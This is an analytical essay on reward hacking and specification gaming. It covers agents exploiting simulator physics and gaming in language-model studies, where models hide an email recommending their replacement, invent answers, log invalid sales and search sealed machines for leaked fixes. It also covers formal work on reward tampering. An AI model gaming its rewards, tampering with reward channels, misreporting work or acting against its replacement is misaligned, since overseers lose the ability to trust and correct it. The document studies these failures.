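A simulator's code fixes the dynamics completely but does not show which parts the designer is relying on. The designer may have measured the floor's friction, chosen the time step to save computing time, and reduced gravity to make early training easier. The overlap was a mistake, but the simulator runs it in the same way as the rest. Inverse reward design needs the environment the designer had in mind, synthesis needs the assumptions in A, and a formula such as "no overlap until Goal" can be written only if someone has named the overlap. A programmer cannot recover any of this information from the simulator alone.

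A useful statement of assumptions could be short. If the designer wrote that legs never overlap and that contact forces never add energy, a program could check both conditions at every step and discard episodes that broke either. The second condition would catch many exploits nobody had foreseen, although the check would need some tolerance for the simulator's rounding errors. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) takes written assumptions much further in synthesis, with checks that extend from the formula to the controller that runs on a robot.

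No list of a designer's assumptions will be complete. As Krakovna and colleagues say of the traffic system, designers make many assumptions without considering them, and some concern the reward itself, such as that the agent cannot interfere with the code that computes it. But a partial list would settle some cases that the code leaves open, because it would show whether the designer had written "legs are solid" as a fact about the hardware or "the figure must walk" as part of the goal.

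## Case reports of agents exploiting simulated physics

Designers rarely write down what they assume about a simulator, so much of the evidence about agents exploiting simulated physics comes from researchers' later accounts of what surprised them. Two papers collect these accounts.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects case reports from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs with a fitness function, which serves as the reward, and breed the next generation from the high scorers. The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The contributors of the chosen submissions became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked.

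Dharna and colleagues extended the project to the rest of AI. They posted a call on social media and approached researchers who had told them a good story before, for instance over drinks at a conference. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and 10 come from public sources such as interviews, papers and blog posts. They promised contributors that they could read the paper before it was final.

The reports in both collections seem to have been checked mainly by asking the people who ran the experiments. Those people know what the agent did and how they fixed it, but their memory of what they wanted beforehand is less reliable. The collections also aren't independent of each other. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both, and Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of DeepMind's case for the broad view, is a co-author of the second.

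### Swimmers that gained energy from rounding

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. Some runs selected for swimming speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates the forces at one instant, moves everything as if those forces stayed constant for a short time step, and repeats.

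The method works well if the forces hardly change during a step. When something oscillates quickly they do change, and the errors can add energy. For a weight on a frictionless spring, Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a step of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy over that second. A weight that swings ten times a second ends up with about 51 times the energy it started with. A real spring would gain nothing.

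Sims's creatures showed the same pattern, although they were more complicated than a weight on a spring and simulated water resisted their movement. The integrator handled typical motion well, but creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts got free energy from it and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. A separate bug in the collision code threw creatures into the air if they knocked the corners of two of their body parts together. Sims patched the simulator, and by the time of publication it used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. Success was still measured by speed through the water, but the creatures that evolved now paddled or wriggled like snakes. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims's web page about the project, also points to video outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating", so the evidence for such behaviour includes video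 as well as recollection.

Sims had a different problem on land. The fitness function was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and then fell over. The physics was realistic, since a real tower also moves fast while it topples. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a misspecified fitness function, although the fix changed the state in which scoring began and not the definition of speed. Only some definitions of a task include that starting state.

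Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator whose time step, and therefore accuracy, depended on each robot's body. To save computing time, the simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and applied a force to push them out. This force added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, changed the calculation of the time step and set a minimum body size.

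### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Neither team is rewarded during the first 40% of an episode, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can prepare.

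The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million episodes the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.

This works because the move action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. A person standing on a box can push only against the box, which pushes back equally hard, so the two barely move. In the simulator, nothing receives the opposite push, so an agent can grab the box it is standing on and pull it along.

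The physics engine, MuJoCo, was applying the force that the environment's designers had specified, so it is not quite right to call this a bug in the physics simulator, as Dharna and colleagues do. Any fault was in the designers' definition of the move action.

Baker and colleagues seem undecided about whether surfing was legitimate play or the exploitation of a flaw. They count it as the fifth of six stages of increasingly sophisticated play, and the hiders' response, locking all the boxes in advance, as the sixth. Yet their discussion lists surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited, and calls for ways to generate environments without such unwanted behaviour. In a post about the project, OpenAI said its researchers had not known the environment supported some of these strategies, so they probably had no view on surfing before they saw it.

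The hiders found a second way to keep ramps from the seekers. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at a particular angle, MuJoCo's contact physics let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Locking the ramp at the edge of the arena has much the same effect on the game, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. People call locking the ramp a defence and pushing it through the wall a glitch because they expect walls to be solid.

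In this game, as in other self-contained games, whether a departure from real physics is a feature or a flaw depends on what the designers intended. A hider can lock a box so firmly that no seeker can move it, just by choosing the action "lock". This is no more realistic than box surfing, but Baker and colleagues included it on purpose, so it is not a glitch.

### A humanoid that did not use its feet

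In a standard benchmark, a simulated humanoid robot must move forward as fast as possible. The episode normally ends when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and prevents the thrashing after a fall from lowering the score of the good steps before it.

Sumeet Batra and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for many different gaits instead of a single best one. It describes each gait by the proportion of time each foot spends on the ground, and it tries to cover the whole range. The team assumed that a proportion of zero was impossible, because the robot would have to travel without its feet touching the ground. When they removed the height cutoff to see what would happen, the humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet barely touching the ground.

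Dharna and colleagues classify this as a weakness in the environment. That seems harsh, since the environment's users had deliberately removed a rule in the hope of seeing unusual gaits. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues had listed a very similar case among unexpected but valid solutions. A search over the gaits of a six-legged robot also found one that kept every foot off the ground, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues mention the resemblance but call both behaviours exploits.

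It is also unclear which part of the MDP the height cutoff belongs to. It is not physics in the ordinary sense, because gravity and friction are the same with or without it. It is not a term in the reward either, although it works much like a penalty, since a robot that falls loses any reward it could have received in the rest of the episode. A designer can write the end of an episode into either the dynamics or the objective, so the same hip-gliding robot could count as exploiting either one.

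### Sorting faults by their repairs

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments. In practice, a flaw counts as belonging to whichever one the researchers changed to fix it.

Dharna and colleagues apply the rule most explicitly to an experiment with the video game StarCraft II. Agents were supposed to learn to win small battles, but they learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own fairly competent program then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the program could no longer intervene, so Dharna and colleagues put the case in the environment category. They add that it would have gone into the reward category if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

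Two teams could therefore classify the same behavior, with the same cause, differently, perhaps because one found the reward easier to edit. A record of repairs is useful to an engineer who wants to know what worked, but it is weak as a diagnosis because either repair can succeed, as the walk/slide example showed.

In an early version of hide-and-seek, the arena had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall during their head start and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Baker and colleagues changed both the environment and the reward in response. They enclosed the arena and gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

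Either repair might have been enough. Solid walls would have kept the hiders in. A hider inside the arena earns −1 per step at worst. If the penalty for leaving applies at every step, as the other rewards do, a hider outside earns 1 − 10 = −9 even while hidden, so it would do better to stay inside and be caught. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the case could easily have gone under rewards, and say they put it under environments because the researchers changed both, but that is a reason to put it in both categories or in neither.

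Their account of the repair is also partly second-hand, because it draws on OpenAI's post and on Clune, who was not an author of the hide-and-seek paper. They say only that the penalty was "presumably" a backup in case agents got past the walls.

| Case | What made it possible | Repair | Would it work under accurate physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Integration errors added energy | Sims patched the simulator | No |
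| Falling creatures | Scoring began while they stood upright | Creatures settle before scoring | Yes |
| Box surfing | Agents could push themselves without touching the ground | None; hiders learned to lock the boxes | No |
| Running away | The arena had no edge | Walls and a penalty | Yes |
| Hip-gliding | The team removed the height cutoff | None reported | Probably |

Box surfing and hip-gliding show another gap in the rule. It can't be applied to a behaviour that nobody repairs, so the editors have to imagine a repair or rely on their own sense of what went wrong.

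Other repairs change neither the reward nor the physics, since a designer can make a repair in any component of an MDP. Dharna and colleagues describe a fusion reactor controller that kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions. Cheney's minimum body size similarly limits which robots can take part.

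Reward and physics can be the same code. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their model of the forces between atoms supplied the fitness function. The algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists patched the model, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a misspecified fitness function, though the error in that function came entirely from the physics model.

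The last column of the table is a better guide to what went wrong than the repairs are, at least when a simulator is supposed to follow ordinary physics. Correcting the integrator is enough to stop the swimmers from cheating. More accurate physics would not stop a tall creature from falling over or a hider from running across an endless plain, so the designer has to specify more of what is wanted in the reward, the starting state or the rules. This difference supports the narrow view's claim that false physics is a separate kind of error, whichever repairs were chosen. The column is less informative for hide-and-seek, because the game was never meant to be fully realistic.

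### Selection and hindsight

Both collections were compiled by asking for surprises. Dharna and colleagues especially wanted ones that could seem unsafe, and gave a sample anecdote to show the level of surprise they were looking for. Nobody counted the experiments in which an agent trained in an imperfect simulator and nothing odd happened, so the collections' totals of 32 and 26 cannot be turned into a rate. The number of cases in each category also cannot show whether bad physics causes more trouble than bad rewards, particularly when the categories depend on how the problem was repaired.

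Lehman and colleagues say the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This impression is some evidence because it comes from experienced people, but they leave a survey of researchers to future work. The hide-and-seek case is better documented than most because Baker and colleagues plotted three independent training runs.

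The ordinary literature has the opposite bias. As Lehman and colleagues point out, papers by convention report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, so exploits that researchers noticed and patched along the way tend to go unreported. Such exploits may well be more common than journal readers would guess.

The anecdotes are also skewed towards exploits that are easy to see. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions produced a force so large that its stored value overflowed to zero, and the simulator gave them perfect scores for putting no stress on the plane. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. A bug that made an ordinary-looking gait 5% faster would probably have gone unreported, although it could mislead someone choosing a controller for a real robot.

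Researchers' reports of their own intentions are harder to check. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome predictable once someone has explained it, and ask readers to trust experimenters who say they were surprised. That seems fair, but researchers can also be surprised by something they are happy to accept, as Baker and colleagues were by surfing, which they presented as a stage of their results. And a researcher who solved a problem by rewriting the reward may later remember the reward as the mistake.

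## Experiments that change the simulator or the instructions

Researchers who patch a surprising exploit often change several things at once and rarely test which change mattered. An experiment can instead change only the collision rule, only the randomness of a model, or only the wording of an instruction.

### Navigation agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether agents that do better in a simulator also do better on a robot. They trained nine agents in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings. Each agent had to reach a point given by its coordinates, using a camera and a position sensor. They then set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and scanned it. Each agent drove the same routes in the scanned copy and in the real room, where it controlled a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The robot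 runs took about 40 hours.

They scored each agent by how often it reached the goal and by "success weighted by path length" (SPL). A failed run has an SPL of 0. A successful run has an SPL equal to the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, so an agent that drives 12 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres gets 0.83.

If agent i scores sᵢ in the simulator and rᵢ on the robot, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores:

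SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²),

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. Near 1, a better score in the simulator goes with a better score on the robot. Near 0, the simulator is no guide to which agent to put on the robot.

Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, the coefficient was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Almost all agents succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely.

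One reason was that agents in Habitat slid along walls they drove into instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines allow this sliding by default because it makes movement smooth for human players. The agents had learned to cut corners by driving into them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. The real robot's bump sensors force it to stop on contact.

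Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. The simulator best predicted the robot's performance with sliding off and no random error. With those settings, the coefficient rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Measured value inversions, which are pairs of agents that the simulator and the robot ranked in opposite orders by SPL, fell from nine to five out of 36 pairs.

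The improvement is probably real, but the exact figures are less certain. Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and room that they used to report the result. With only nine agents, the rough 95% intervals are also wide, from −0.55 to 0.75 around 0.18 and from 0.41 to 0.97 around 0.844.

Five of the nine agents show what the collision rule did to SPL.

| What the agent sees | Sliding in training | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Robot |
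|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | On | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour | On | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour | On | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth | Off | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour | Off | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

With sliding on in the simulator, the agent with estimated depth outperforms the first agent in the table by 0.10, but on the robot it does worse by 0.06. With sliding off, the simulator results rank the two agents in the same order as the robot results.

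The last row fits somewhat poorly with the description of the agents as cheats. That agent trained without sliding and so could not have learned to exploit it, yet its score still falls from 0.69 to 0.42 when sliding is turned off. A forgiving collision rule raises the score of any agent that bumps into things, whether or not it has learned to exploit the rule. On the robot, the three agents that trained with sliding averaged 0.61 and the six that trained without it averaged 0.55, even though Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The second group also trained with random errors in movement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding in training. The study is good evidence that allowing sliding makes a test unreliable, but much weaker evidence that training with it makes agents worse.

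### Sliding becomes a rule of the task

The competition's next set of rules, AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), turned sliding off and cited these findings. It also removed the position sensor and added random errors to movement and sensing. The movement errors came from measurements by the team whose error model Kadian and colleagues had found it best to leave out, so their experiment supported turning sliding off but not adding the movement errors.

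The winning SPL fell from 0.948 in 2019, for agents with colour and depth cameras, to 0.21 in 2020, though the loss of the position sensor may account for much of the drop. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the 2021 winner reached 0.74, close to the 0.76 that an agent with perfect positioning could reach, and the organisers retired the task as solved.

A follow-up study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Truong, Chernova and Batra, 2020), lists "sliding off" in its description of the task, next to the time limit and the maximum number of collisions. In practice, then, people who run benchmarks do treat the dynamics as something to specify, as the broad view holds. The paper gives a narrower reason for turning sliding off, which is that the robot stops when it hits a wall. That claim can be checked against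 the robot.

However, the robot's behaviour is partly a design decision. It stops on contact as a safety precaution, but a robot with a smooth bumper and no cut-off might well slide along a wall. The original setting could be more accurate for that robot.

*Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) compares two benchmarks in which agents follow natural-language directions through scanned buildings. One still lets agents slide along obstacles and the other doesn't, a difference of one line in a configuration file.

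### What the collision rule does to published results

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions. Each agent ran twice on the same 1,839 episodes, with the same weights, episode order and random seed. The two runs differed only in whether a collision made the agent slide or blocked its move. Blocking lowered the success rate by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points, depending on the agent.

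This does not show that the collision rule was at fault. Habitat does not simulate rigid bodies for these agents but keeps them inside a map of the floor space. Both rules simplify what happens when a robot hits an obstacle such as a chair, and finding out which is closer to reality requires a physical test with a particular robot.

The same experiment also revealed an apparent fault in the scoring. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal, whatever it hits on the way. With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful episodes included at least one collision. Pham and colleagues built a guard that vetoes forward steps likely to end in a collision. With blocking on, the guard raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points for the five agents they tried it on, because agents no longer got stuck. With sliding on, it made more of the successes collision-free but did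 not change the success rate, so the standard score did not reflect the improvement. An owner who minds scratched furniture would want a different score under either collision rule. Blocking just happens to discourage collisions, as a penalty in the reward would.

Sliding can also mislead researchers who only want to compare methods in simulation. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained agents to find the place shown in a photograph, using the same collision rule in training and testing. A simple network trained only by reinforcement learning succeeded 83.6% of the time with sliding and 31.7% without. A larger network, which had first learned to judge the relative position of two views, succeeded 90.5% of the time with sliding and 81.7% without. The larger network's advantage was therefore 7 points with sliding and 50 without. Monaci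 and colleagues report a consensus that sliding should be off, but Habitat still had it on by default, and at least one well-known result depended largely on that default.

Wrong dynamics can even help in training. The winners of a 2022 competition that forbade sliding, An, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)*, tried several combinations:

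| Sliding in training | Sliding in testing | Escape routine | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 51.98% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.93% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 48.6% |
| No | No | Yes | 45.0% |

The escape routine is a short hand-written program that tries a few other directions when the agent gets stuck. With it, agents trained under the false rule did slightly better than those trained under the true one. An and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that never gets stuck sees more of the building. The routine changed only the agent, and it recovered nearly all the lost success.

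### A controller trained inside a learned game

Habitat's programmers chose its collision rule, but nobody chooses the errors in dynamics that a neural network learns from data. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained such a network on 10,000 recordings of random play in a Doom scenario where the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's imitation of the game and tested it in the real one. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and a score above 750 counts as solving the scenario.

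In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to giving a player the memory of the game engine.

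They addressed this problem by making the imitation random. The network produces a probability distribution over several possible next moments instead of predicting a single one, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the imitation samples from that distribution.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
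| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who acts at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the controllers from the two lowest temperatures did.

More randomness helped in two ways. First, it made the monsters fire. At a temperature of 0.10 the network almost always takes the most likely continuation and never the less likely one in which a monster fires, so no fireballs appear, whatever the controller does. This doesn't quite count as exploitation, since nearly every policy gets a near-perfect score and there is nothing to learn. Second, randomness made real exploits unreliable, because a movement that puts out a fireball depends on the network making a particular mistake, which it won't make on every attempt if the outcome varies. Training therefore rewards dodging, which works under most of the variations. Beyond a certain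 point, the simulated game becomes too hard to learn from, and the score in the real game drops again.

The reward was survival time in every row, so the differences come from the dynamics. The added randomness did not correct the network's model of Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber replaced a model that was too easy with one that was too hard. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored 174 points higher in the real game than in training. They also needed the real game to find out which temperature worked.

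Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, met the same problem in a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The final policy trained only inside a learned model and won 70.2% of its real games from one side of the map against the opponent supplied with the game. (From the other side it won none, and neither did the supplied opponent when it played itself.)

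Before that, training had repeatedly collapsed. Real wins fell to almost nothing within a few updates, and no measurement taken inside the model showed the drop. The model had matched the real rate of tower falls in its training data, but in the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred, as one would expect if a policy drifts towards situations where the model overestimates its success. Kieto retrained the model on the policy's latest real games. To isolate the effect, it ran the same training recipe from the same starting policy in the old model and the new one. The resulting policies won 49.0% and 58.2% of 600 real games each, a difference of 9.2 points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

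The biggest gain in the project came from editing the reward. Experience points were too easy to earn in the learned model, so Kieto halved the reward for them and added rewards for progress. The win rate rose from 5.7% to 33.7%. As in the walk/slide example, changing the reward helped compensate for an error in the dynamics.

Learned models also remain unreliable as tests. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two existing kinds of learned model overestimated how often robot-arm policies succeed. They overestimated most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad ones look alike. Aligning the model's dynamics brought its estimates closer to those of a conventional simulator. This is the same comparison as in the scanned room, except that another simulator stands in for reality.

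### Telling a language model what not to do

For a language model, the dynamics are the software it works through, and the designer can also tell the model what they want. Such an instruction is part of the MDP's starting state and changes neither the reward nor the dynamics.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. A customer service agent can withhold the rating link from angry customers. A data-entry worker can invent an answer to a task whose description is missing. An email assistant can hide a message recommending its replacement, and a salesperson can log an invalid sale to reach a quota. Two settings, one easy and one hard, are programming problems with a test that expects a wrong output. The last two are multiple-choice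 questions where the highest-scoring answer is false or harmful.

Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is of limited use for choosing a model now. The experiments that vary a single factor should stay useful for longer.

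One experiment varied the training by comparing four pairs of models, in which the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning. The second model gamed the settings between 32% and 170% more often. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

In another experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told the models not to use the exploit in question, for example not to choose which customers receive the rating link. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming dropped to nearly zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming ones. Such instructions would probably help less in real use, because designers can forbid only the exploits they have thought of.

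Another experiment gave models an honest alternative when a task could not be done properly, such as permission to skip an item. In the data-entry setting, the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. The change worked less well in the programming settings.

If adding a sentence to the instructions stops the behaviour, the lack of that sentence was one of its causes, and it is fair to suspect the specification. For example, a model told to finish every item, but not what to do when an item is blank, has received a poor instruction. Gaming that continues despite an explicit prohibition is harder to blame on the specification. A model that does what its instructions forbid has not satisfied even the literal specification, unless "the specification" means only the program that computes the score. If the broad view counts the simulator as part of the specification,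 it should count the instructions too, and gaming that violates them is then disobedience.

### Looking for answers that are not there

In the navigation studies, the exploit disappeared when sliding was removed. *Coding or Cheating?* examined a case where the designer had closed the loophole in advance, but the agents still looked for it.

In the study, Yuntao Gui gave coding models 20 difficult repairs from three large open-source projects. Gui removed all later history from each project, cut off the network and made the files read-only, so the agents could not find the official repair. Each model tried each task three times. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison searched for the answer at some point. They usually began with an honest attempt and turned to searching when it stalled, first in the project's recorded history, then in its underlying storage, and finally across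 the rest of the machine. Two of the easier tasks prompted no searches. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline and was flagged only for inspecting installed software, which Gui considers ordinary engineering for that task.

Some of the other flagged searches may also be innocent, since programmers look through system files for good reasons. But the recorded reasoning of some models makes an innocent explanation less likely. One model guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the copy it had been given might still contain the future fix.

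The environment contained no answer, so a leak in it cannot have produced the searching. Gui proposes that the models learned a shortcut in earlier training environments that did leak. This fits with Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning raised gaming by 301% on average in programming tasks, compared with 43% elsewhere. Gui's explanation is still a conjecture, because Gui had no access to the models' training. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one in sealed environments and one in leaky ones, and then give both the same sealed tasks.

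If the conjecture is right, an agent could misbehave in an MDP whose reward, dynamics and starting state are all as the designer intended. The mistake would lie in an environment that somebody else built for training months earlier.

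## Reward tampering, where the dynamics reach the reward

An agent can also raise its reward by changing whatever produces the reward. Sutton and Barto's model of a task rules this out. They hold in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the computation of reward must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily" because that computation defines the task.

Under this modeling rule, an agent can influence its reward but cannot change it arbitrarily. A walking robot, for example, constantly affects its reward by moving, but it cannot simply pick the number. The rule may not hold in a real system, because it puts the reward computation in the environment, which the agent acts on.

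*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a mismatch between theory and practice. The theory assumes that an agent can raise its reward only by changing the states that the reward mechanism takes as input. But when developers train a general-purpose AI system, the system might also be able to act on the computer that stores the rewards.

A bug in a simulator can let an agent tamper with its reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a capable agent could perhaps use it to set the score directly. Such an agent would be exploiting the game's dynamics to change its reward, so it is hard to say whether the dynamics or the reward was at fault.

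### True and observed reward

An earlier paper, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added one component to the MDP to represent faulty rewards. In a corrupt-reward MDP, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function C determines what the agent receives instead:

R_observed(s) = C(s, R_true(s)).

In most states, C returns the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

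The model has only one set of transition dynamics. According to a footnote in the paper, one could drop C and list a true and an observed reward function instead. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe the pair as exactly analogous to their own true and proxy rewards.

The corrupt-reward MDP also represents very different failures in the same way. A racing boat that circles through the same targets has a high observed reward and a low true one, and so does an agent that hijacks its reward channel, although the boat never interferes with the scoring program. The formalism was designed to unify such cases, so it does not distinguish tampering from the other failures.

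Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent cannot solve the problem from its rewards alone. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which a state with true reward r, between 0 and 1, has true reward 1 − r instead. The mirror world's corruption function undoes this reversal, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true returns in the two worlds add up to the number of time steps, so it does badly in one if it does well in the other. The robot in the shower cannot tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

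Someone therefore has to supply an assumption, for example that rewards are reliable whenever the robot is back in the laboratory.

### A register in the walk/slide example

Suppose the robot's reward is a number in a register, and that the robot has a third action in Start, Tamper, which sets the register to 2 for ever. The robot then stays where it is. This adds an absorbing state, Tampered, in which the observed reward is 2 per step. The intended reward there is 0, because the robot is not at Goal. (The 2017 paper caps rewards at 1, but halving every reward in the example would meet that condition and change nothing else.)

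Tampering takes one step, so the visit count for Tampered is 10 − 1 = 9. The observed return is 18 and the intended return is 0.

| Policy | Observed return, simulator | Intended return, simulator | Observed return, reality | Intended return, reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Slide | 8.90 | 8.90 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Tamper | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Switching from walking to tampering raises the observed return and lowers the intended return under either set of dynamics. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, and tampering counts as reward hacking under the definition that holds the dynamics fixed, although that definition still fails to cover the slide.

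The two rewards are the same at Start and Goal, the only states that walking and sliding visit. They differ only at Tampered, and this difference counts under the definition because the dynamics let the robot get there. If the Tamper action never worked, every policy would have a visit count of 0 for Tampered, and the difference would not affect any total. (Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable, so strictly, Tampered would drop out of the model.) A lock on the register would therefore make the two rewards equivalent without changing how either is written.

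The lock has to be fairly reliable to deter a robot that maximises its observed reward. Suppose each attempt at tampering succeeds with probability p, and the robot tries again after a failure. The observed return from tampering is then 2 × (10 − 1/(0.1 + 0.9p)), which exceeds the 8.18 from walking once p is above about 0.077. A lock that fails one time in ten would therefore not deter the robot.

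An inaccurate simulator can protect against tampering. If the designer left the register out of the simulator, Tamper would do nothing there and have a value of 0, while in reality it has an observed value of 18. Walking and tampering would then form a value inversion between the simulator and reality, so the two transition models would be exploitable in the technical sense. But a robot trained in this simulator would never learn to tamper, whereas one trained in a corrected simulator would. The protection would end once the robot started learning from its rewards in the real world.

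### Reward functions and their inputs

Everitt and colleagues (2021) define tampering in a way that excludes the racing boat. They separate the intended reward from the observed reward, as before, and then examine the process that produces the observed one. That process usually contains an implemented reward function, which is a program, and a way of giving the program information about the world. Reward function tampering means inappropriately influencing the program or the feedback that trains it, while input tampering means inappropriately influencing the information. A self-driving car would be tampering with its input if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

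Their main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area and is meant to collect diamonds. One tile sets the value of each rock, and another sets the value of each diamond. Walking onto either tile switches its value between −1 and +1. A standard agent that maximises its observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

In a standard MDP, the special tiles are ordinary parts of the state, and switching them is an ordinary transition. They count as a reward function only because somebody interprets them as one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". Their definition also needs a list of conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward to match the intended one, such as the agent leaving the tiles alone.

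Input tampering also depends on the designer's intentions. It occurs when an agent moves the relation between its camera's image and the relevant facts outside the range the designer intended. An agent that turns its head changes the image without tampering. If it tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the image becomes a worse indicator of where the diamonds are. Recognizing this as tampering requires knowing that the designer cares about diamonds.

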